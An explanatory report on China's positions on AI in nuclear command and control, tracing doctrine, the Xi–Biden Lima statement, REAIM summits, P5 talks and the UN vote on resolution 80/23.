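# China's positions on artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control

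## How nuclear command works and who speaks for China

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders to its forces. Computers have done part of this work since the Cold War. Governments now argue about how much of it artificial intelligence (AI) should do, and whether they can hold one another to a limit. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions, and then pressed China and Russia to do the same. China declined at first. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2025 China abstained when the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems. "Human control" can cover one step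 of the process or all of them, from detecting an attack to sending orders.

### From alert to order

If a rival fires missiles at China, infrared satellites can detect the heat of the rocket motors soon after launch, and ground radars can find the missiles some minutes later, when they rise above the horizon. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a missile launched from a nearby submarine takes much less time. At this stage, AI could separate faint signals from background noise and combine readings from several sensors into one track.

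Officers at a warning centre then assess whether the attack is real, how large it is and where the missiles will land. Software could compare the track with known missile types and estimate the probability of each explanation. An error at this stage is dangerous because everyone later in the process relies on the assessment. A leader told that an attack is "95 per cent certain" has minutes to act and probably no separate way to check the figure.

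Next, staff brief the leaders on what is under attack, which forces would survive and what replies are possible. A program could draft the summary, simulate the consequences of each reply and rank the replies. The leaders would still choose, but from a list that the program had prepared.

The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands China's armed forces and decides whether to use nuclear weapons. That decision is the only step that Xi and Biden named in 2024. The order must then reach the launch units in a form they can authenticate. Wood, Stone and Corbett, in a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, thought it would most likely go straight from the commission to the nuclear units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman's 2026 survey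 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites their work. AI could reroute the order around damaged links or detect an intruder in the network. Kania's *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (2019) counted at least two very-low-frequency radio stations for reaching China's missile submarines. She expected secure underwater communication to remain difficult enough to raise questions about how much authority the submarines' crews should have. Finally, launch crews check the order and fire, and AI might help to steer the missile.

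Nearly all of these uses are decision support, in which software sorts data, gives warnings or proposes options to people who then decide. Under automatic launch, a program that classified an attack as real would send the firing order itself. The same warning software could be used in either arrangement, but only decision support requires a person to act between the warning and the launch.

Diplomats and soldiers say a human is "in the loop" when a system cannot act until a person authorises it, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. A fully automated system leaves the human out of the loop. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the first definition to a 2012 US Defense Department text about weapons that engage specific targets. That definition fits the firing of a missile better than a long chain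 of warning and advice, because a government could keep a human in the loop at the moment of decision and let software do almost everything before it. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found a "broad but loose consensus" among nuclear-armed states for a human in the loop, but no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations and no active talks among the major ones on how to put the principle into practice.

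### What Chinese nuclear policy asks of the system

China's declared policy is no first use, meaning it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. The fullest recent account is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper that China's State Council Information Office published in November. It describes a strategy of self-defence and a nuclear force kept at the minimum level that national security requires. It says the weapons exist to deter others from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China.

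A state that will only retaliate can absorb an attack, confirm who launched it and respond later, provided it trusts that enough of its weapons will survive. Strategists call this a second-strike capability, and it removes much of the time pressure from NC3. It also depends heavily on survival, because a small force has few missiles to lose and leaders must still be able to send orders to the missiles that remain.

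In the same white paper, the State Council Information Office wrote that China is improving "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response", along with survivability. It described command as "highly centralized" and said that units must follow the orders of the Central Military Commission with the strictest accuracy. It also said that laws and technical safeguards prevent any unauthorised or accidental launch. Leaders who refuse to delegate a launch to their own officers have an obvious reason not to delegate it to software, but this is an inference. The nuclear policy passage does not mention AI, and the sentence on keeping "relevant weapons systems" under human control comes from the white paper's discussion of military AI in general.

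The office also explained why outsiders learn little about the hardware. It argued that transparency about "intentions and policies" has the most practical value, and that each state should decide for itself what else to disclose. It added that no measure for reducing nuclear risk can apply universally, because the nuclear-weapon states differ so much in forces, policies and circumstances. A common rule on AI in NC3 would have to overcome that objection.

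Chinese officials have kept to this doctrine since. In April 2026 Sun told the review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) that no first use, self-defence and the minimum level "will not change" (*Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, 2026). He did not mention AI. In October 2025 he had promised that China's willingness to engage in dialogue on strategic risk reduction would not change (*Statement at the General Debate by Mr. SUN Xiaobo*, 2025), but in April he promised this only of its "efforts" to reduce strategic risks. The new wording may be accidental, but in the April speech he also said that China had "no interest" in a multilateral dialogue on arms control and strategic stability that another country, evidently the United States, had proposed.

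### Early warning and the speed of retaliation

Good early warning would let China's leaders retaliate while incoming missiles are still in flight, a posture that strategists call launch on warning. Launching then could save Chinese missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy. China has traditionally lacked this option, and without early warning its leaders can retaliate only after warheads land.

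Launching on warning makes a state more vulnerable to false alarms. It may discover the mistake only after starting a nuclear war, whereas a state that waits for explosions would discover it when none occurred. If China launched on a false alarm, it would also unintentionally break its policy of no first use. AI could reduce errors by sorting sensor data better, but faster decision-making would leave people less time to question the software's output.

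Kania found that Chinese strategists in 2019 worried about the opposite error, that their sensors might miss a real attack. She took the military's new emphasis on "rapid reaction" to imply a capability for faster counterattack. She also cited the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, as one authoritative assessment that such a posture could be consistent with no first use. The reasoning is presumably that the enemy has already fired, so China's launch comes second even if no warhead has yet exploded, but this holds only if the warning is correct.

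Whether China is moving to launch on warning is disputed. Its early-warning sensors are improving. At the 2018 Zhuhai Air Show, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group showed a family of radar and satellite warning systems, one of them meant to support "strategic counterattacks and anti-missile operations", though Kania cautioned that little technical information backed up the advertising. Fiona Cunningham, another specialist on Chinese nuclear forces, estimated in 2019 that progress on early warning could take at least ten years. More recently, Wood, Stone and Corbett described a layered network of over-the-horizon radars, warning satellites and radars for low-flying cruise missiles. Saalman relays their description but still calls the development "alleged". The US Defense Department went further in past annual reports to Congress, describing China as pursuing launch on warning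 under the name "early warning counterstrike".

The 2025 white paper does not settle the matter, because its language about "rapid response" dates back to at least 2015. That year's defence white paper, which Kania quotes, contains almost the same list, with "rapid reaction" instead. Official denials do not fully address the claim either. In June 2026 a reporter asked the Defence Ministry about SIPRI's finding that China was still expanding its arsenal, and about American and Japanese complaints of a massive, opaque build-up. Senior Colonel Chen Xi, a ministry spokesperson, called such talk "unfounded speculations" and restated China's policy of no first use and of keeping its nuclear forces at the minimum level, according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). That answer is compatible with a faster second strike, at least on the 2013 reading.

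### Who speaks for China

Most of what China says abroad about AI and nuclear weapons comes from diplomats. The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control develops policy with other departments, organises treaty negotiations and guides Chinese missions overseas. In November 2026 the ministry listed Sun Xiaobo as the department's director-general and Wang Daxue as its only deputy. Sun also led the Chinese delegation to the 2026 session of the First Committee, the UN General Assembly committee for disarmament and international security, where he attacked American "absolute strategic advantages" and the Golden Dome missile defence programme, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026), from a UN dialogue in Xi'an in August, shows that he is responsible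 for both AI and arms control at the ministry.

The ambassador for disarmament affairs delivers many of the detailed statements. Shen Jian held that post through the 2025 votes and was still speaking as ambassador on 15 June 2026. By 16 October, Li Chijiang was ambassador. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) quotes him reaffirming China's no-first-use policy. A 2025 staff list from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs names a Li Chijiang, very probably the same person, as deputy director-general of the arms control department.

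The Defence Ministry answers questions about the forces themselves, as Chen did in June. The Central Military Commission, not any of these offices, commands nuclear weapons. Of the people in this account, only Xi, the commission's chairman, both speaks for China and controls its nuclear command system.

China's diplomats have a settled position on military AI in general. Shen presented it to the First Committee in October 2025, in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate* (2025). He said that military uses of AI carry long-term risks for strategic security, governance and ethics, and that regulation could build trust and help prevent an arms race. He asked states to be prudent and responsible, to follow "human-centered" principles and "AI for Good", and to make rules through broad multilateral consultation. He did not mention nuclear command in this passage. Earlier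 that month, Sun told the same committee that the United Nations should be the main platform for discussions of military AI and warned against "discriminatory and exclusive standards".

By June 2026 Shen was more specific about weapons, though not about nuclear weapons. He called military AI an irreversible trend and said that all relevant weapon systems should stay under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The word "relevant" leaves it unclear whether he meant warning radars, command networks or only missiles.

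### What public sources show about AI in Chinese NC3

China's official documents disclose almost nothing about nuclear command or AI's role in it. Saalman found that the 2017 national AI plan mentions nuclear matters only in connection with power station safety. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the military's institutions, has few concrete details of any kind on NC3. Saalman ranked the United States first of three countries for official material on AI and nuclear weapons, with China "a distant second" and Indian officials reluctant to discuss the subject at all.

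Technical papers, company material and procurement records are more detailed, though they mostly concern tools that NC3 could use rather than NC3 itself. The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state missile company, had begun work by 2015 on deep learning for recognising targets and on combining data from several radars. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, whose manoeuvres defeat simpler forecasts. In 2020 the Strategic Support Force, a military branch since dissolved, reportedly ordered an AI platform to warn of cyberattacks. After an AI upgrade in 2022, the Jilin-1 observation satellite identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. Military researchers have also connected an experimental system to Baidu's and iFlytek's language models to teach it about unpredictable human opponents.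 Any of these tools could support detection, assessment or advice, but there is no evidence here that a Chinese nuclear unit uses them.

Outside analysts fill the gap with inference, and their confidence varies even within one work. Saalman's executive summary lists decision-making and situational awareness in radars, early warning platforms and two bombers among the functions that China "has integrated". The body of her survey says only that the H-6N and H-20 bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion" and that AI has "the potential" to improve the guidance of nuclear missiles. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The Chinese AI discussions she surveyed do not mention China's submarine-launched missiles.

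It is also unclear how separate China's nuclear and conventional networks are. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, connects its conventional units to the military's integrated command platform. In 2019 Kania knew of no nuclear unit on that platform, and described dedicated nuclear links by radio, fibre-optic cable and satellite. She also saw some interdependence between the underlying surveillance and communications systems. If that persists, AI that the military buys for conventional war could affect what nuclear commanders see, even if no one decided to put AI into NC3.

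## From the Western call for a pledge to the Xi–Biden statement

### The 2022 pledge and the American appeals

In the summer of 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, to the NPT Review Conference. In one line, they promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. This commitment became the standard the three governments wanted others to meet. They described it as long-standing policy and did not mention AI in the paper.

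The promise was the seventh of nine items on reducing nuclear risk, and China would probably have had trouble accepting the document that contained it. The three governments opened by condemning Russia's war against Ukraine. They called for a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons and encouraged other states to match their openness about nuclear budgets and modernisation plans, which China regards as each state's own business. They offered the risk-reduction items for the whole conference to endorse, but made no request to China by name. Britain had been a little more direct that June. In its defence AI strategy, quoted by the Arms Control Association, it promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times and encouraged other nuclear states to make similar commitments.

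On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, of the US State Department's arms control bureau, told reporters that the United States had committed to having only humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he said, according to Fox News. The News International reported that he thought it would be especially welcome "in a P5 context", meaning from the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. China's Defence Ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

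Dean's summary mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the commitment also covered the actions that inform that decision and carry it out. China eventually accepted a version very close to Dean's.

American and Chinese officials held their first bilateral talks on AI in Geneva later that month. On 13 May, a US spokesperson declined to confirm that nuclear command would be a priority at the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. Washington issued its summary of the talks two days later.

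The claim that Beijing had refused became public on 24 June, when Tarun Chhabra, director of technology at the White House National Security Council, was asked about the Geneva meeting at a conference in the United States. According to The Washington Times (2024), he repeated the American view that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and said that China did not agree. This is an American account of a closed meeting, and its central claim reached the public as a journalist's paraphrase. It does not specify which wording the Americans had proposed, or whether the Chinese officials rejected the principle or only declined to state it jointly.

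Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, gave a milder account at the same conference. He said China was reluctant to discuss anything that could limit its growing arsenal but might talk about AI. He added that both countries understood "on some level" the challenges AI posed for nuclear command.

### The Seoul summit

In September 2024 South Korea hosted a summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted its Blueprint for Action, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The Blueprint's nuclear passage repeated the trilateral commitment almost word for word, calling human control and involvement "especially crucial" for the same range of actions. China attended the summit but did not adopt the Blueprint. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons but is not a party to the NPT, endorsed it. The organisers had not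 invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

Fortune's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), overstates the Blueprint, which is not legally binding and bans nothing. China turned down the whole document, so its refusal does not show what it thought of the nuclear passage. GZERO Media gave no Chinese explanation, but reported experts' view that China had already signalled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, while avoiding direct official statements about nuclear weapons and AI. On that view, China was avoiding a commitment more than opposing the idea.

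### What the two governments published after Lima

Xi and Biden met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House issued a readout, and China's Foreign Ministry issued its own, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces. A ministry spokesperson added more detail the next day in the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The table compares the joint passage on AI in these three official texts.

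| Point | White House readout | China's main readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "affirmed" | "stressed" | "affirmed" |
| Candid and constructive dialogue on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International cooperation and AI "for good" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dealing with the risks of AI systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Making AI safer | Yes | No | Yes |
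| Prudence in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

The principle therefore appears in China's main readout as well as in the overview. All three English texts use the same key phrase, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which officials had almost certainly agreed on before the meeting. The phrase does not mention AI, and only the surrounding text makes clear that AI is the subject.

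The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw a trace of Chinese reluctance in the main readout because the nuclear line comes last in the body of the text. This is thin evidence, since AI was the last of the joint topics in that readout and the nuclear line closes the AI passage. "Stressed" is also, if anything, a stronger verb than "affirmed". Whoever edited the main readout cut the language on AI risks, AI safety and military AI but kept the sentence on nuclear weapons. An editor who wanted to play down the nuclear commitment could have cut that too and left it to the spokesperson.

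### What each wording covers

The trilateral commitment covers the actions that inform a decision on nuclear use, the decision itself, and the actions that carry it out. The informing actions include most of the steps from detecting missiles to briefing leaders. The Lima statement covers only the decision. The trilateral wording requires human control and involvement in the other two stages as well, but it still allows extensive use of AI in them.

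An invented example shows what the difference could mean. Suppose that warning software screens 1,000 sensor events a year, such as space launches and falling debris, and that none of them is an attack. The software wrongly classifies 0.1 per cent of them as attacks. On average it therefore raises

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false alarm a year.

Suppose that the software reports directly to the country's leader. No officer looks at the sensor data, and the leader has a few minutes to decide and no other information. Whether or not the leader then fires, a human being has controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the arrangement satisfies the Lima wording.

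The same arrangement is hard to reconcile with the trilateral wording. Classifying the event informed the decision, and it is hard to think of a more critical action, yet no person controlled it or took part in it. However, the three governments' paper does not define "critical" or "involvement", so under a loose reading the engineers who set the alarm threshold were involved.

The leader in this example is also easy to mislead, because software that is right about 99.9 per cent of harmless events can seem nearly infallible even when almost all its alarms are false. If a real attack came once in a thousand years and the software always caught it, there would be about a thousand false alarms for every true one, so any particular alarm would have roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If officers checked each alarm against a separate sensor and caught 99 out of 100 false ones, a false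 alarm would reach the leader about once a century. Unlike the Lima wording, the trilateral wording points towards a check of that kind.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, doubt that either sort of pledge is enough. People may trust a machine too much, or distrust it when it is right, and there is no simple way to verify that another state is keeping its promise. They propose that governments agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, for instance below one in ten million a year, and estimate the actual probability by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails. To meet that limit in the example above, even with the officers in place, the leader could launch on no more than one in 100,000 of the false alarms that got through. It is not obvious how anyone would measure that rate. Saltini and Pan concede that such methods are weak on human and organisational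 failures, which are most of the problem here.

### Why China agreed in November

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would not explain the change. At a briefing in Lima, published by the White House, a reporter asked how Beijing's position had shifted since it declined the Seoul text. Sullivan said he could not speak to China's decision-making. When pressed, he said the two sides had not had this agreement when Xi and Biden met at Woodside, California, in 2023, but had it now. He left the reporters to "fill in the gaps", so the explanation that follows is inference.

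The wording may be the main reason China accepted the Lima statement but not the Seoul text. The Seoul text used the broad formula, which refers to informing and executing, while the Lima statement used the narrow one. A government that is improving its early warning, and sees uses for AI there, gives up nothing by accepting the narrow formula. China's abstention in 2025 on UN resolution 80/23, which went further than the Lima statement, fits this explanation. The Geneva talks are harder to reconcile with it. If the Americans asked there for only what Dean had described in public, then China refused in May roughly what it accepted in November, and something besides the wording must have changed.

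One explanation is that the form of the request had changed. China and the United States wrote the Lima sentence together as equals, whereas in Seoul China would have been endorsing language that three Western nuclear powers had written two years earlier. Chinese diplomats regularly object to rules they think a small group has made for everyone else, so this explanation is plausible even if the Geneva request was narrow.

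Timing may also have helped. The spokesperson's overview mentions the transition between American governments and says Xi was ready to work with Biden "and his successor". A short statement of principle was an easy way to show that relations could still produce results. The Lowy Institute points instead to American persistence, citing earlier reports that Washington had been pressing a reluctant China. Persistence and an easier commitment could both have contributed, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

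### How much the statement matters

Sullivan said the Lima statement was the first of its kind by the two countries, and that "you need to start somewhere". He saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing about either subject. Mennesson and Harjani, writing in October 2025 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, thought the statement had sent an important signal to other countries, nuclear-armed or not.

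The sentence is also stronger because it carries the name of Xi, who chairs the commission that would order a nuclear launch. A later Chinese official could much more easily reinterpret a diplomat's assurance about "relevant" weapons.

However, the statement is not binding, and neither government defined human control or offered a way to check compliance. It rules out something neither was about to do. The RSIS paper stressed that both countries have been exploring AI in other parts of NC3, which the statement does not cover, and described it as unrealistic to expect limits there while relations were so poor.

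The Lima statement does very little to constrain technology. It leaves open almost every use of AI that a nuclear planner might want, whether for warning, assessment or drafting options. Its value is mostly diplomatic and depends on whether the two governments build on it. Sullivan had no assurance that the next administration would, and Mennesson and Harjani judged further steps unlikely in the short term.

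### From the white paper to the Trump–Xi meetings

China addressed human control again in its November 2025 arms control white paper, which calls for human beings to take "ultimate responsibility" and for ensuring that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". The Arms Control Association cites this passage, along with the Lima statement, as evidence of China's position on nuclear use.

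Whether the sentence covers nuclear weapons depends on the word "relevant". A nuclear missile is a weapons system, and it would be strange for China to demand human control of armed drones but exempt its most destructive weapons. However, the sentence appears in the white paper's passage on military AI, not in its passage on nuclear policy. Most likely, it includes nuclear weapons by implication. If so, it goes beyond the Lima statement in one respect, because human control would apply to firing a weapon as well as to the decision to use it. It still would not clearly cover a warning radar or the software behind it.

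Chinese officials used nearly the same words in February 2026 at the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain. Li Chijiang, then deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the delegation. He said relevant weapon systems should always remain under human control and countries should abandon the "obsession with absolute military advantage", according to the ministry's readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. He also said China would keep developing military AI but would not join an arms race.

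Of the 85 countries that took part, 35 signed the summit's declaration. China did not, and this time neither did the United States. Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, suggested that China found principles such as "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would lock in the leading countries' advantage. Jin thought both powers also worried that rivals might sign and then cheat. The ministry's readout does not include these reasons.

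The United States, like China, was absent from the list. Three months later, in its national report for the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. A government can evidently stay out of a REAIM declaration and still commit to human control of nuclear weapons, so China's refusal in Seoul is weaker evidence about its nuclear policy than the headlines of 2024 suggested. The gap in scope has also outlasted Biden, since the United States still applies the principle to informing and executing, stages that the Lima statement left out.

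Xi and Trump took up AI themselves that autumn. Speaking about AI as a whole at the White House in September, Xi said that its development should be "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the American side announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reported. Analysts who spoke to ABC News expected modest steps at most, because both governments see AI as central to their economic and military competition.

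The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the US and Chinese accounts differ. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. In it, Xi proposes that the two countries work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the readout does not say that they agreed to do so.

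If Bessent's account is right, the understanding is broader than the Lima principle, since a nuclear launch would count as a major military operation. It is also looser, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. An officer who only watches a system but has the power to stop it might qualify. Neither Bessent's quoted remarks nor the Chinese readout mentions nuclear weapons, so neither restates the Lima principle. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in China that week, and the three reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

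## AI in the P5 process and the United Nations vote

### Fu Cong's proposal to the five nuclear powers

China and the Western nuclear powers already had a regular forum for discussing AI. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers have held talks since 2009, when Britain hosted the first conference in London. These talks, known as the P5 process, cover nuclear doctrine, ways to reduce risk and the five states' duties under the treaty. The five take turns coordinating the process, usually for about a year each. The meetings are closed, and joint statements need the agreement of all five, so a single government can block any wording it opposes.

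On 3 January 2022 the P5 issued a joint statement declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The next day Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told reporters in Beijing that the five should talk "more directly" about global security. "Strategic stability goes beyond nuclear," he said, according to The Japan Times. He proposed adding outer space, missile defence and "even AI and other emerging technologies" to the agenda. The term "strategic stability" usually means a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or engage in an arms race. Chinese officials use it more broadly, as Fu did here.

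Fu asked the P5 states to discuss AI some months before the trilateral commitment, and more than two years before Paul Dean asked China for a pledge "in a P5 context". Fu wanted the discussion to cover all the technologies that affect the nuclear balance, and his quoted remarks do not mention human control. Dean was asking for a declaration about who decides on nuclear use, which China could have made without any talks.

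He did not list the advantages for China, but some are fairly obvious. If the five discuss only nuclear weapons, the natural subjects are how many each state has, how open it is about them and whether it still produces fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that warheads need. China is on the defensive on all three. At a UN First Committee session on nuclear weapons in October 2025, France's delegate, speaking also for Britain and the United States, complained that one nuclear-weapon state was engaged in a "significant and opaque buildup" and had declared no moratorium on fissile material (transcript, United Nations, *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting*, 2025). The delegate did not name China, but no other member of the five fits the description.

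The United States would also have to answer questions if the agenda were wider. American interceptors might stop some of the Chinese missiles that survived a first strike, and American satellites might help find China's mobile launchers before they could fire. Software that searches satellite images for launchers would increase that danger, even if a human authorised every American launch. The talks that Fu proposed might have addressed this worry, which a pledge on human control does not address.

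A wider agenda also gives the five states more to disagree about. A government that did not want a particular nuclear commitment could delay it by insisting on progress on missile defence first. Fu's proposal may reflect a real concern about American technology, a wish to delay, or both, and his remarks don't show which mattered more.

### China's term as coordinator

China coordinated the P5 process in 2018–19 and took over again in August 2024. A month before its second term began, China submitted a working paper to a preparatory meeting for the 2026 NPT Review Conference, proposing that the five nuclear-weapon states negotiate a treaty promising not to use nuclear weapons first against one another, or issue a political statement to that effect. China already has a no-first-use policy, so only the other four, which all keep the option of using nuclear weapons first, would have had to change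 their doctrines.

A no-first-use treaty and a rule on AI in NC3 could both make an accidental nuclear war less likely. The treaty would limit what leaders may decide, so no government would need to reveal how its command system works. Because a rule on AI in NC3 would apply to the system itself, outsiders could hardly judge compliance without learning something about it. China's government is secretive about its nuclear hardware, so the treaty would suit it better. But the treaty would not protect anyone from a false alarm, because a leader who believed the alarm would think the other side had already broken the treaty.

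Xi and Biden issued the Lima statement about three months into China's second term as P5 coordinator. It was China's clearest commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, but China made it with the United States alone. A P5 version would also have needed agreement from Russia, Britain and France, and the British and French would presumably have wanted their own broader wording.

### What the General Assembly demanded

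States without nuclear weapons are not in the P5 process, but they have a large majority in the UN General Assembly. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It has four operative paragraphs containing the Assembly's requests and decisions, and a longer preamble giving the reasons for them.

In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until states have eliminated the weapons. A resolution of this kind does not bind governments. The demand applies to whole systems, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also applies to systems that contain no AI, since the Assembly wrote "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology".

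The Assembly's demand is broad but sets a loose standard. Unlike the Lima wording, it covers the earlier hypothetical warning software, which reports directly to a leader with no officer checking the alarms, if that software counts as part of the command system. But the Assembly defined neither "control" nor "oversight". A government could argue that engineers who review the software's record every month are overseeing it, although they could not help a leader with a few minutes to decide. A government could also argue that warning sensors are separate from command, control and communications, because the resolution does not list the parts of that system.

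In the second paragraph, the Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to adopt and publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control and oversight of NC3 systems that use AI, and establishing that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the NPT recognises, so the request was probably not addressed to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

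The sentence could rule out only automatic launch, which no government says it wants, or "initiate" could also cover any program whose alarm or recommendation prompts leaders to consider a launch. The wider reading would put much of the decision support that interests military planners in doubt. A government planning to use AI in early warning would want to know which reading applied before it voted yes.

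The Assembly asked states to voluntarily inform "relevant forums" about their policies and how they carry them out, "without prejudice to national security". In the third paragraph, it stressed the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control, and named meetings of treaty parties among the places to work on them. In the fourth, it put the subject on the agenda of its next annual session, which began in September 2026.

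In the preamble, the Assembly complimented China by taking note of the Lima statement, quoting its key phrase and urging "other similar explicit declarations". It then took note of the broader commitment that France, Britain and the United States had made together, but credited it only to France and Britain.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft, then numbered L.56, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, almost certainly on 31 October. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives those figures but dates the vote to 6 November. According to the United Nations transcript, the committee's chair said on 30 October that the committee would act on the nuclear weapons texts "tomorrow", and by the afternoon of 31 October delegates were already explaining their votes on L.56.

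A month later the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The other three opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reported that the remaining nuclear powers, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

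The states that would have to carry out the resolution's demand did not support it. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, welcomed the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk. It listed the resolution's limits as rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

### China's explanation of its vote

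After a vote, a government can briefly state its reasons in what is called an explanation of vote. China's delegate gave one on 31 October that covered several resolutions. The UN's transcript is machine-generated, and the delegate probably spoke in Chinese through an interpreter, so the exact wording may not be reliable.

On L.56, the delegate said that China supported "people-centered military AI", recognised that military uses of AI carry potential risks, and had always kept its nuclear weapons absolutely safe, reliable and controllable. The delegate also said that the draft's aim of reducing nuclear risks contained "commendable elements". But the delegate objected that certain paragraphs "unduly emphasize" the security risks of military AI, that the draft touched on "sensitive issues such as nuclear command control and communication systems", and that it did not adequately address the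 legitimate concerns of all parties, "particularly nuclear weapon states".

China abstained on the draft as a whole and on two paragraphs that the committee voted on separately. One is the sixth paragraph of the preamble, in which the Assembly warned that malfunctions, intrusions and biases could lead AI systems to produce "hallucinations" and misleading outputs, which could result in an accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. China's first objection, about overstated risks, fits this paragraph well. The other, the fourth operative paragraph, only puts the subject on the next year's agenda.

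The abstention on the agenda is the more surprising of the two, because earlier that month Sun Xiaobo had told the same committee that the United Nations should be the main platform for discussing military AI. China then declined to support a further UN discussion of AI in nuclear command, most likely because Chinese diplomats treat nuclear command as a separate subject, to be discussed among the nuclear-weapon states or in a forum that works by consensus. The same speech offers some support for this explanation. On another draft, which set up a group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, China's delegate wanted a larger role for the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member has a veto.

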